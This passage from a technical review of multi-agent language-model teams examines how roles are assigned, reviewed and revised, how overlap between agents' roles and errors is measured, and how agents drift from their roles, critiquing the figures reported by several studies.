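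Even a reliable three-point gap would not show the effect of role review alone, because this version of the system also lacked the Plan Observer. The 20 stories were also not typical, since the full system scored 90.0 on them and 82.0 on all 100, which implies an average of 80.0 on the rest.

Trivia stories may also be a poor test of whether review helps. Any agent can attempt any of the questions using the underlying model's knowledge, so a missing specialist does little harm. Review should matter more when an overlooked role leaves part of the job undone, as in the ice draft, but the AutoAgents experiments include no measured test of this.

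### Trying out models for a role

The Agent Observer cannot tell from an agent's description whether the agent will do the job well. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* tests this directly through tryouts called Meta-Debate. The tryouts determine which underlying model fills each given role, but do not invent or rewrite roles.

The roles came from two existing debate systems, MAD and DMAD. In MAD, one agent argues for an answer, a second argues against it and a third judges. In DMAD, the roles are ways of reasoning: working step by step, starting from a more general version of the question, or writing a program. The candidates were Claude 3.5, Nova Premier and Pixtral Large, none of which is current. Another language model drafted the scoring criteria from a few sample questions and the role's description. Each candidate then scored all the trial answers, including its own, from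 1 to 5, and one model could win several roles.

The criteria cover correctness and fit. In one example, a candidate for the opposing role agreed with the first debater, whose answer was wrong, and received a 2. Another candidate disputed the answer and received a 5.

On the 448 questions of GPQA, the results were as follows.

| How models were assigned to roles | MAD | DMAD |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in every role, the best single-model team | 54.24% | 58.93% |
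| Best of three random assignments | 55.58% | 60.27% |
| Meta-Debate | 59.15% | 66.29% |

Meta-Debate thus answered 22 more questions correctly than the all-Claude team under MAD and 33 more under DMAD. The study also used two sets of questions about images, MathVision and RealWorldQA, but reports accuracy on them only for single models and single-model teams. Its abstract claims improvements of up to 74.8% over single-model teams and 29.7% over random assignment. The largest relative gains in the GPQA results are 32.5% and 23.7%, respectively, and nothing else in the paper explains the higher figures.

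The trials also give Meta-Debate an advantage that has little to do with roles. Each trial is an attempt at the question, and accuracy is one of the scoring criteria, so a model often wins a role because the panel thinks it has found the right answer. Generating and scoring nine attempts might produce much of the same gain without a debate. The study doesn't compare Meta-Debate with a vote over the nine trial answers or with submitting the highest-scored one.

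The experiments also ran with the models' randomness turned off, so three copies of one model would submit essentially the same trial for each role.

### Peer review of new roles

Roles that a team reuses across many questions can be reviewed more slowly. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026), teams revised themselves after each batch of training tasks. An agent could propose adding a role, removing one or changing a role's instructions. Each team had a chair, which received the task, called on the other agents and submitted the answer. Hwang and colleagues compared four ways of deciding on proposals.

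| Arrangement | Who can propose | Do teammates review? | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Every agent | No | All proposals go forward |
| Collaboration | Every agent | Yes | A count of supporting and opposing reviews |
| Conformity | The chair | No | The chair |
| Competition | The chair, a post that passes to the top scorer | Yes | The chair, after reading the reviews |

A proposal passes the review stage once more than half of the teammates who worked on the task, excluding the proposer, have commented on it. In a team of four, two comments are enough, even if both oppose the proposal. If too few teammates comment, the proposal passes 180 seconds after its last edit.

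Under collaboration, opposing reviews take effect at the end of the round, when the team drops any proposal with more opposing reviews than supporting ones. The team keeps a proposal if the reviews are tied or if nobody reviews it. All four arrangements then allow at most two role additions or removals per round. In early runs without this cap, some teams grew from six roles to as many as 17.

Finally, the old and new teams each attempt the same 20 held-out problems, and the harness undoes the changes if the new team does clearly worse. If the old team solves 10, for example, the changes are undone only if the new team solves 8 or fewer. This test is imprecise. A change with no effect on a team that solves half of such problems would still be undone about a quarter of the time, while a change that lowers the true success rate from 50% to 40% would be kept about 40% of the time. Hwang and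 colleagues chose a loose threshold because rerunning an unchanged team altered the outcome on about a third of the problems.

The experiments covered all 27 combinations of three mixes of weaker and stronger Qwen models, three methods by which agents learned from experience, and three benchmarks. The benchmarks were LoCoBench (programming in large codebases), GAIA (questions that need web searches) and OfficeQA Pro (numerical questions about documents). The table compares collaboration, which includes peer review, with the arrangement called "none".

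| Benchmark | Collaboration better | Collaboration worse | Equal | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoBench | 8 | 1 | 0 | +6.6 points |
| GAIA | 5 | 4 | 0 | +0.2 points |
| OfficeQA Pro | 4 | 4 | 1 | −0.7 points |

Collaboration did better in 17 of the 27 comparisons, worse in nine and the same in one. Tossing a coin 26 times would give a split at least this uneven about one time in six. The benefit on LoCoBench looks more solid, but collaboration changes more than how roles are reviewed. Its agents also write and share notes on one another's strengths and weaknesses, which agents in the "none" condition do not. Hwang and colleagues developed each team only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

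The study's most prominent result came from competition, where a team scored 74.2%, 25 points above a strong agent that learned alone (49.2%). In that team, the chair passed from a weak planning agent to the strong web-search agent, which then did most of the work by itself, and most of the other roles fell out of use. The gain came from putting a capable agent in charge. Across all the study's runs, larger improvements tended to go with smaller teams, although the link was modest (a rank correlation of −0.32).

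Reviewers should therefore be willing to remove roles, which does not always require a committee. In a LoCoBench team of only strong models, the chair under conformity removed the developer and told the planner to write the code. That team reached 87.2%, compared with 82.8% under collaboration.

Peer review looks better in a smaller experiment with Mistral models on the same benchmark. Teams of the stronger Mistral model began at 55.2% and grew from six roles to eleven instead of shrinking. In the "none", "conformity" and "competition" conditions, more sessions ran out of time, and scores fell to 45.8%, 31.3% and 33.0%, respectively. Timeouts stayed at their original level only in the "collaboration" condition, where the score rose to 58.9%.

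Both arrangements had peer review, so its presence can't explain the difference. One possible reason is that opposing reviews could block a proposal under collaboration, whereas under competition the chair could go ahead despite them. But the arrangements also differ in how much agents share and in whether the chair changes, and each was run only once.

### Testing a role change against the score

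In *Roles with Rails*, Ge and Guo (2026) used a test instead of a vote to decide which role changes to keep. Their system, SERO, keeps a pool of roles for each kind of task and picks a few of them for each question. People wrote the starting pools, which held seven or ten roles. During training, SERO could add a role, remove one or leave the pool unchanged. It kept a change only if the change respected five "contracts" and raised the score.

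These contracts are conditions on the team as a whole. The ice team could break each of them:

- Capability: every kind of expertise the task needs must remain. Removing A would leave nobody able to find the displaced volume.
- Communication: agents must be able to use one another's messages. C can't use the volumes if A and B never pass them on.
- Validation: somebody must still be able to catch and repair errors, such as the assumption of fresh water.
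- Aggregation: one protected role makes the final decision. Here that is C, which no edit may remove.
- Output protocol: the answer must arrive in the required form, for example as a number of millimetres.

In SERO, a small trained network chooses whether to add or remove a role, and a language model writes any new one. The code rejects roles with missing fields and near-copies of existing roles. The team then answers the same training task with the old pool and with the new one. SERO keeps the edit if the new pool scores higher and otherwise restores the old pool. During a warm-up period, SERO can't remove roles, and on two of the three benchmarks it also keeps edits when the scores are equal.

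A single task is weak evidence for a permanent change. In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, rerunning an unchanged team changed the result a third of the time. If the same were true of SERO, and half of those changes were improvements, a useless edit would pass the score test about one time in six. The true rate for SERO may differ, but a dozen useless proposals could easily leave a couple of useless roles in the pool.

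The test also needs a known answer. SERO can use it in training because each task comes with a score. But a team facing a new question can't check whether a different set of roles would answer it correctly, so it has to rely on judgement, as the AutoAgents observers do.

Ge and Guo tested SERO with three small models on planning, competition mathematics and physics, and questions about tables. They compared it with six alternatives, including single agents and teams with fixed roles.

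| Underlying model | SERO | Best alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.63% | 44.12% | +1.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.53% | 61.02% | +5.51 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.84% | 40.54% | −0.70 |

Little of this gain comes from revising roles. When Ge and Guo froze SERO's pool of roles but kept the rest of the system, scores with Gemini fell by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The planning pool hardly changed during training anyway, with either Gemini or GPT-4o-mini, and some of the roles that SERO added for the questions about tables were never used in the final evaluation. Removing "credit", a running estimate of each role's contribution that helps SERO choose which roles to use and in what order, had a much larger effect than freezing the pool, lowering the two planning scores by 10.0 and 13.2 points.

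Careless revision can make roles worse. In the experiments, a version that chose edits at random scored on average about 1.5 to 3 points below the unedited starting pool with all three models. With GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, its results also varied much more from run to run. People had already written sensible roles for the starting pool, so random changes were more likely to damage them than improve them.

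### Whether criticism leads to changes

Correct criticism of a role helps only if the team acts on it, but none of these studies reports how often such criticism led to a better role. The closest evidence concerns criticism of answers. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of handling such criticism, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems.

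In one team, a Planner broke the problem down, an Executor wrote an answer and a Reviewer either passed it or sent it back with advice. In the other, three equal agents discussed a shared answer, which any of them could revise and all of them had to approve. (The study calls this second arrangement "broadcast", but it has nothing to do with Dochkina's Broadcast protocol for choosing roles.)

| Measure | Team with a Reviewer | Three equal agents |
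|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism followed by a changed answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Rate of successful repair after criticism | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The specialist Reviewer was right more often, but its advice usually changed nothing. In one case it supplied a corrected answer and the team submitted the old one. Part of the gap between the two teams arose because the Executor could ignore the Reviewer's advice, whereas each of the three equal agents could replace the shared answer directly. The equal agents' discussion also used more tokens, about 616,000 per problem compared with 400,000 for the specialist team.

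Yang and colleagues tried two fixes. Requiring the Executor to acknowledge each criticism reduced the share of useful criticism that led it to change its answer from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. Putting the advice directly into the Executor's working text raised accuracy to 86.3%, even though only 22.7% of useful criticism led to a change, so following more advice can't be the whole explanation for better results. In a smaller replication with Gemma 3 models, the reviewers were again accurate and their advice was again often ignored, but the overall ranking of the systems changed.

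Role reviews plausibly suffer from the same problem, though this is an inference. Like the Executor here, the Planner in AutoAgents receives comments on its own draft and decides what to do about them. It could agree that no agent is checking for salt water and then leave the roles unchanged. However, role changes are easier to enforce than corrections to an argument. A harness can delete a redundant role, or prevent the run from starting until an agent has the right to submit, without the Planner's agreement.

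Enforcing every objection would also be risky. The three equal agents acted on useful criticism far more often, but they also abandoned more correct answers after mistaken objections. If a reviewer mistook the ice question for the freshwater puzzle, it might object to A's density of 1.03 as a needless complication. A Planner that ignored this objection would keep the role that leads to the correct answer of 0.6 millimetres.

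## How overlap between roles is measured and reduced

A role review can remove a duplicate role only if the duplication is visible in the descriptions. Agents with different descriptions can still do the same calculation, or make the same mistake even when their calculations differ. Researchers have tried to measure overlap in descriptions, calculations and mistakes, and have found that differences between descriptions are a poor guide to the other two.

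### Descriptions, work and mistakes

A team that divides up a question, like the ice team, needs its members to do different work. But a team can also have every agent answer the whole question and then vote. Of the three kinds of difference, only differences in the agents' mistakes directly improve the result of a vote.

Suppose three agents each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 0.7³ = 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If they always make their errors on the same questions, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one agent.

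Other patterns of error give results outside this range.

| How the errors fall | Majority right |
|---|---|
| At most one agent is wrong on any question | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 78.4% |
| All three agents are wrong on the same questions | 70% |
| Exactly two agents are wrong whenever any agent is, with each pair equally common | 55% |

In the last row, each pair of agents fails together on a different 15% of questions, so the vote is wrong on 45%. A team whose agents make partly different mistakes can therefore do worse than three identical agents.

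*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, estimates how many independent votes a team is worth with the formula

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and no number of extra voters can bring the total above 1/0.3, or 3.3. The formula comes from the variance of the vote count, so it is only a rough guide to accuracy.

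Wrong answers to open questions can also differ from one another. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. If two of five agents correctly answer 0.6 millimetres to the ice question and the others answer 0.2, 2 and 20, the right answer wins, but it loses if the other three all mistake the question for the freshwater puzzle and answer zero. The result of the vote therefore depends on how often agents give the same wrong answer, as well as how often they are wrong on the same question.

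*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures overlap as the rate at which two models agree when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer and for models that were individually more accurate. Using different models doesn't remove the overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weak models in the group may also have lowered the vote's score, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

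### How MorphAgent pushes profiles apart

*MorphAgent* (Lu, Shao and colleagues, 2024; revised 2025) is a detailed attempt to measure and reduce overlap between role descriptions. Its agents, usually three copies of one model, start with identical profiles. In one example, every agent begins as a "collaborative agent with unique perspective".

The agents then go through a warm-up stage of up to five rounds before they start on the task:

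1. The harness scores the profiles for clarity, differentiation and alignment with the task.
2. It turns the scores into written feedback for each agent.
3. Each agent rewrites its profile, taking account of the feedback and of the other agents' updates.
4. The stage ends early if the scores reach a set threshold.

Suppose an agent describes itself as a data scientist focused on AI, while its colleagues are an AI specialist and a machine learning expert. The agent receives feedback that lists the two similar profiles, with a prompt to "think about other roles that you can take on" while keeping its profile clear and relevant to the task. Copies of the same model tend to pick duplicate roles when they choose simultaneously, and reading each other's updates may help them avoid this. During the task, each agent decides whether to act or skip its turn, and it can revise its profile again based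 on the results.

All three scores use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

Role clarity is a weighted average:

clarity = β₁ × DEP + β₂ × ENT + β₃ × SKILL, where β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = 1.

DEP measures grammatical complexity as the average number of words in the phrases attached to words in certain positions, such as subjects and objects. ENT measures vocabulary variety with the entropy formula −Σ q log₂ q, where q is a word's count divided by the number of different words. The harness scales both results to between 0 and 1. SKILL is γ times the average similarity of the profile's words to a "skill" embedding, plus (1 − γ) times the share of words that might name a skill.

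Role differentiation compares every pair of profiles:

differentiation = h(average of 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs),

where h is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1.

Task-role alignment has two parts:

alignment = α × S_sim + (1 − α) × S_cap.

S_sim is the average cosine similarity between the task and each agent's profile. S_cap measures how closely the agents' apparent ability matches the task's difficulty, and equals 1 − |C_task − average C_agent|. C_task is ½(1 + the task's similarity to words like "complex" − its similarity to words like "simple"). C_agent applies the same formula to an agent's profile, with words like "expert" in place of "complex" and words like "novice" in place of "simple".

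These formulas use only the text of the profiles and the task, not what the agents have done, so an agent can change its estimated ability by adding the word "senior" to its profile. The clarity score also favours elaborate sentences. "Find the volume of the melted ice" is a clear role, but it would probably score poorly on grammar and vocabulary.

### What the differentiation score means

Lu and colleagues trace five versions of one agent's profile, written for a question about whether medical negligence caused a death. The profile's differentiation score rises from 0.0068 to 0.5051. How much progress this represents depends on h, which they call a sigmoid without giving its formula.

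The usual choice is the logistic function, h(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). With it, a score of 0.5051 would require an average dissimilarity of ln(0.5051 / 0.4949), or about 0.02. The profiles would be almost identical after the rewriting, with a cosine similarity of 0.98.

However, Lu and colleagues can't have used the plain logistic function. Dissimilarity is never negative, so the lowest possible score would be 0.5, but the agent started at 0.0068. A steeper curve centred on 0.5, such as 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5))), gives 0.0067 for identical profiles. On that curve, a score of 0.5051 would mean a dissimilarity of 0.50. This curve is only a guess, and nobody can convert the published scores into similarities without the real one.

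A team can score high for differentiation and still be useless. Lu and colleagues tested the score on several invented teams. A team made up of a "person who works with money", a "team player with good communication skills" and an "experienced professional in the field" scored 0.71, while a team of a graphic designer, a content strategist and a video editor scored 0.68. Lu and colleagues conclude that differentiation can mislead unless it is read alongside alignment. But alignment is also a coarse measure. For alignment with the task of running a clinical trial of a cancer treatment, a healthcare team scored 0.42, a finance team 0.39 and the vague team 0.36.

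### When pushing roles apart hurts

Lu and colleagues tested the scores separately on 300 problems from BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date.

| Scores used to revise the profiles | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.67% |
| Clarity only | 50.00% |
| Alignment only | 49.66% |
| Differentiation only | 41.66% |
| All three | 52.00% |

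The full system solved only four more problems than the version without scores, which could easily be chance. The version that used differentiation alone solved 27 fewer, a gap of about twice the standard error, so the evidence that differentiation alone does harm is stronger than the evidence that the full system helps. In other tests, the full system was compared with a version that didn't optimise the scores. It solved two more problems out of 150 when the team moved from programming to general reasoning, and eight more out of 150 when the team moved to mathematics. Larger teams did no better on competition mathematics, where teams of three, five and ten agents solved 140, 139 and 138 of 210 problems.

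Lu and colleagues suggest that the programming tasks were too simple to need diverse roles, which is plausible because each task calls for one correct program and every agent needs to be able to write Python. An agent that receives feedback only on how much it resembles the other agents may move away from programming altogether. Lu and colleagues note that a programmer and a chef would score well on differentiation. On the ice question, an agent asked to be less like two physicists might become a historian of polar exploration, which would raise the differentiation score but lose the team a check on the density of salt water.

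Other attempts to vary agents have also helped little. *MARS* (2025) gave reviewers different temperaments, such as conservative or aggressive, but the only improvement was a marginal one on MMLU. Random variation already made the reviews differ, and the aggressive reviewers often criticised correct answers. *Model Capability Dominates* describes a similar failure with voters that used different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards.

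But near-identical roles aren't a safer choice, according to Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. They tested 23 open-weight models in debates between three copies of the same model, using 50 odd personas such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each model, they ranked all 19,600 possible trios by how distinct the personas were in the model's own internal representation. If the three pairwise cosine similarities are a, b and c, their measure is the determinant

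1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c².

A trio's distinctness score is 0 when two of its personas are identical and 1 when all three pairwise similarities are zero. The experiment then covered 11 trios for each model, from the least distinct to the most.

The least distinct trios scored lower than a debate without personas, by 4.3 points on school mathematics, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on commonsense questions. Greater distinctness either made no difference or helped slightly. On MMLU, the most distinct trios scored 2.9 points higher than the least distinct, which was still below the debate without personas. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that personas themselves lower scores and that redundant personas lower them most.

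The second part of that conclusion is less certain, because the content of the personas changed along with their similarity. The least distinct trios consisted of near-copies of an evaluator concerned with a single metric, which may be a bad persona for solving problems regardless of the other agents' personas. None of the personas was written for the task, so the results don't contradict the harm that Lu and colleagues found when agents moved away from useful roles.

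In the same experiment, more distinct descriptions did not lead to more distinct answers. The rank correlation between how distinct a trio's descriptions were and how often its agents disagreed in the first round averaged −0.01.

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) provides a counterexample, in which personas judged which stories resemble each other. Personas with more distinct perspectives were less accurate individually, but their errors were 19% less correlated and they gained more from voting. After voting, the two sets of personas had similar accuracy, at 75.3% and 76.0%. Distinct roles can therefore produce different mistakes, perhaps especially when a question allows several readings, but here the benefit did little more than make up for the lower individual accuracy.

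### How similar is the reasoning?

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) compared agents' written reasoning rather than their role descriptions. Three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, an older open-weight model, worked on 100 school mathematics problems as a methodical solver, a skeptical verifier and a concise expert. The average cosine similarity between their reasoning texts was 0.888, and it was about 0.90 on harder problems from the MATH dataset.

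Patel also calculated an "effective rank", exp(−Σ p log p), where p is each singular value's share of their total. The singular values describe how far the three embeddings spread in each direction. The effective rank is 1 if the texts are identical and 3 if they are completely unrelated. Patel got 2.17 and interprets this as the diversity of roughly two independent lines of reasoning.

That reading gives the number too much weight. Any three texts with pairwise similarities of 0.888 have an effective rank of about 2.2, so the effective rank adds little to the similarity figure. An equally reasonable version of the formula, which squares the singular values before converting them to shares of their total, gives about 1.4, and neither result is a count of independent reasoners.

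There is also no comparison with three agents that share one prompt. Texts about the same problem contain the same names, numbers and operations, so their embeddings will be similar. A sentence giving the volume of displaced salt water as 97.1 cubic centimetres is nearly the same as one giving it as 100, but only one of them leads to the right answer. Patel acknowledges that embeddings partly confuse a shared topic with shared reasoning. A different embedding model gave a similarity of 0.908 on 50 of the problems. Deleting the roles and checking whether the agents' work changes would be more informative.

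Patel also tried to reduce the effect of overlap on the vote. After reading extracts from one another's reasoning, the agents answered again, and each agent's vote counted in proportion to its average distance from the other two. This method scored 87%, compared with 84% for a majority vote among five ordinary attempts. In a repeat run, both methods scored 85%.

With only three agents, this weighting can hardly change the outcome. If the distances between the agents are d₁₂, d₁₃ and d₂₃, the first agent's weight is proportional to d₁₂ + d₁₃, while the other two have a combined weight of d₁₂ + d₁₃ + 2d₂₃. One agent can therefore never outvote two that agree, and the weights matter only when all three give different answers. In another version, Patel adjusted the embeddings mathematically until their similarity was exactly zero. This removed the measured overlap without changing the agents'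 reasoning, and it gave every agent the same weight, so the result was an ordinary majority vote.

### Comparing mistakes directly

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, avoided the problem embeddings pose by recording when each agent was wrong. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The skeptic looked for contradictions and gaps, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked that the evidence covered every part of the claim. The test used 1,950 examples from six datasets, including WiCE, which contains claims from Wikipedia.

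| Pair of agents | Error correlation, all datasets | Error correlation, WiCE |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptic and advocate | 0.516 | 0.288 |
| Skeptic and domain expert | 0.645 | 0.405 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.858 | 0.927 |

The average across all datasets is 0.67. By the formula for effective votes, the three agents were equivalent to about 1.3 independent agents. The advocate and the domain expert made nearly the same mistakes despite having clearly different instructions. The skeptic's mistakes differed more, but the harness checked for a majority before checking for the skeptic's veto, so the other two could decide the verdict without the skeptic.

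Correlations also depend on the questions. On a dataset of claims with four parts, the panel failed to accept 96% of the claims that the evidence supported, and the errors of the skeptic and the advocate were almost perfectly correlated (0.983). Discussion may also have raised the correlations, because the agents read one another's arguments before the second round. Ji did not run three agents with identical prompts, so it is unknown whether the roles reduced the overlap at all.

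Rewriting the roles helped only a little. Ji used a language model to study the panel's failures and revise its instructions, then tested seven alternative versions on 120 new examples. The best version raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%. The whole gain came from seven examples on which the original panel had declined to give a verdict. The best version failed on 49 examples, and no other version solved any of them. Ji suggests giving agents different evidence, tools or underlying models instead, but did not test this.

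### Testing for complementary contributions

The agents' contributions need to fit together as well as have little overlap. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) looked for synergy, the information-theory term for information that two sources provide jointly but neither provides alone. In the ice question, the answer requires both A's figure and B's. If both agents reported the displaced volume, their information would be redundant.

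Riedl's main experiments used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in a guessing game. In each round, every agent named a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and did not know the other guesses or the size of the group. If all ten respond to "too high" by lowering their guesses by 5, the total falls by 50 and may overshoot the target. The group does better if some agents adjust while others repeat their previous guesses.

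For each pair of agents, Riedl split the information that their current guesses give about their next guesses into four parts:

total information = unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + redundant + synergistic.

To check that a pattern came from coordination, Riedl recalculated the measures on shuffled data. One kind of shuffle mixed up which agent had made which guess. Another kept each agent's sequence but shifted it in time, so the agents no longer responded to the same moments in the game.

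Riedl tested 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents had only the rules of the game. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, an occupation, a personality and values. The third added an instruction to consider what the other agents might do. Personas made stable differences between agents more common, and the extra instruction made them more common still. In the third condition only, the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted how far the group would be from its target in the next round. Riedl calls this goal-directed complementarity.

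The description is somewhat generous. A third agent added almost no predictive information beyond the best pair, which Riedl explains by the agents converging on a shared pattern that made much of their information redundant. The three conditions also had similar success rates, with no significant difference. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). This fits the ice example, where A and B need different tasks but the same understanding of the question.

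It isn't clear how much of the effect depends on the personas, because Riedl never tested the extra instruction without them. The method is also hard to use for diagnosing a single team. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and the strong results came from pooling hundreds of groups.

### Limiting what agents copy

Even well-separated roles can merge when agents read one another's drafts. In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (June 2026), Qiu and Gill call this "role collapse", where several agents converge on nearly identical proposals. Their study used four agents to tutor a simulated student. One broke problems into steps, one corrected misconceptions, one offered encouragement and one prompted reflection. Each agent proposed a reply, reviewed anonymous copies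 of all the proposals, revised its own, then voted.

The safeguard is in the prompt for the revision step. It tells each agent to keep its own teaching aim primary, then adds two limits:

- "You may incorporate at most 1 peer idea", and only if the idea clearly improves the agent's own proposal.
- "Do not copy another role's full strategy."

In the ice team, such a rule would let A borrow C's reminder about salt water but not take over the calculation of the water level.

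A worked example in the study suggests the safeguard is weak. The student could not decide between "altitude" and "elevation" as the word for height above sea level. At first, the step-by-step agent explained both words and asked the student to choose, while the misconception agent gave the answer directly. After revision, both agents said "elevation" was the precise term and asked whether the distinction made sense. The encouraging agent had also said "elevation" was more precise. Only the fourth agent still asked the student to work it out, and its proposal won the final vote.

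Qiu and Gill present this example as evidence that discussion changes the substance of the proposals. It did, but it also made three of them more alike. They did not test the system without the safeguard, so the convergence might have been worse without it. They suggest that counting how often each role wins would reveal role collapse, but four nearly identical proposals could win equally often. Comparing the proposals before and after revision would be a better check.

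The rule is also hard to enforce, because ordinary code can't count the ideas in a paragraph. A harness could set a firmer limit by showing each agent only one other proposal, but this might hide the correction the agent most needs.

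## When agents leave their roles

The tutoring agents that converged on "elevation" had started with different teaching aims and moved away from them during the discussion. This is role drift, in which an agent leaves its own role, often for a teammate's, while its role text stays the same.

### What counts as drift

Role drift differs from overlap that exists from the start. If the role texts of A, B and C all include finding the displaced volume, the three agents do the same work without drifting from their roles.

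Leaving a role also differs from losing sight of the task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "goal drift" when a temporary subgoal displaces the overall goal. An agent can cause this by following its role too faithfully. C, whose role includes checking for freshwater assumptions, might stay in role but keep asking for new checks after A and B have used the right density, so that the team never submits an answer.

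Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, define role drift as a breach of a role contract, an explicit list of what a role requires and forbids. Unlike the contracts in SERO, which govern changes to a team's roles, these apply to single messages. They help classify otherwise difficult cases. Suppose a reviewer reads C's work and writes that the level rises by 0.6 millimetres. If it repeats the figure to report that it has checked it, it is doing its job. If it submits the figure as its own answer, it has taken over C's job. If it repeats the figure without checking anything, it has done nothing forbidden but has not done what the role requires.

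A planner that solves the problem correctly is harder to judge. The Planner studied by Yang, Thakur and colleagues is not allowed to state a final answer, so a planner under that rule breaks it even when its answer is right. This does no harm if the team wants only a correct answer, but a team that wanted a second, independent calculation may have lost it, because the next agent can copy the planner's figure.

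### How often agents drift

In the best-known count, few failures come from agents leaving their roles. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classified the failures in 1,642 records of teams at work. "Disobey role specification" made up 1.5% of the failures, and "task derailment", which is closer to goal drift, made up 7.4%. The categories add up to 100%, so these are shares of the failures and not of the runs.

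Agents can hurt a team's results even if they rarely leave their roles. In ChatDev, a team of agents modelled on a software company, an agent sometimes ended discussions without the consent of the agent playing chief executive. Task success rose by 9.4% after Cemri and colleagues fixed this.

Other studies report much higher rates. Maliha and colleagues used an automated judge to assess a team of twelve agents guided only by role prompts, and it classed 32.6% of turns as out of role. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over hotel rooms, cars or supplies. An agent took on its partner's identity in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of deal. In one case, the customer agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

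These figures count different things. A list of failures will tend to miss a planner that breaks its contract but gets the right answer, while a judge that checks every turn can catch it. The negotiations also involve long conversations between two agents with competing interests, unlike a team that shares a goal. Still, they show how easily drift escapes notice. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for drift only in the conversations that ended in a deal, about 93% of the total, so every case they found was in a conversation that counted as a success.

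In a simulation reported in *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures are not measurements of working agents.

### Why agents drift

Agents may leave their roles because the role text stays the same length while the conversation grows. A 60-word role makes up 10% of a 600-word input but only 1% of a 6,000-word input. Models don't give every word equal weight, but as the input grows, the role may receive less attention and have less influence on the next message. Li and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2024 after finding drift within eight rounds of conversation.

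In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested whether reminding models of their role helps them stay in it. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day, across 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Every four turns, four model judges rated the student's recent messages on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

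| Help during the conversation | First score | Last score | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| Full persona repeated | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% figure overstates how much the new instructions helped, partly because it covers only the period after turn 8, when help could first take effect. By then, the students without help had already lost about eight of the 20 points they lost in total. Over the whole conversation, the new instructions reduced the loss from 19.9 points to 7.7, or by about 61%. The model that wrote the instructions also saw the judges' ratings for each of the 18 symptoms, so it was correcting what the judges would score next.

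The harness removed each reminder or repeated persona after one reply. On the fixed schedule, scores held roughly steady in the stretches with a prompt and fell by about five points in those without one. The stretches without a prompt include the steep early fall, which exaggerates the contrast, but the pattern fits the idea that an agent needs its role description nearby in its context. Leins and colleagues found no overall advantage in waiting for drift before intervening.

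It is uncertain how far this carries over to working roles. A simulated student has to keep up a manner of speaking, while agent A in the ice team has to find one volume and stop. The score could also fall because the conversation moved on to subjects where symptoms are less likely to show. However, *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that personas faded faster in conversations with a goal than in those about the persona itself. The models also began to respond more as they do without a persona, which suggests a return to default behaviour.

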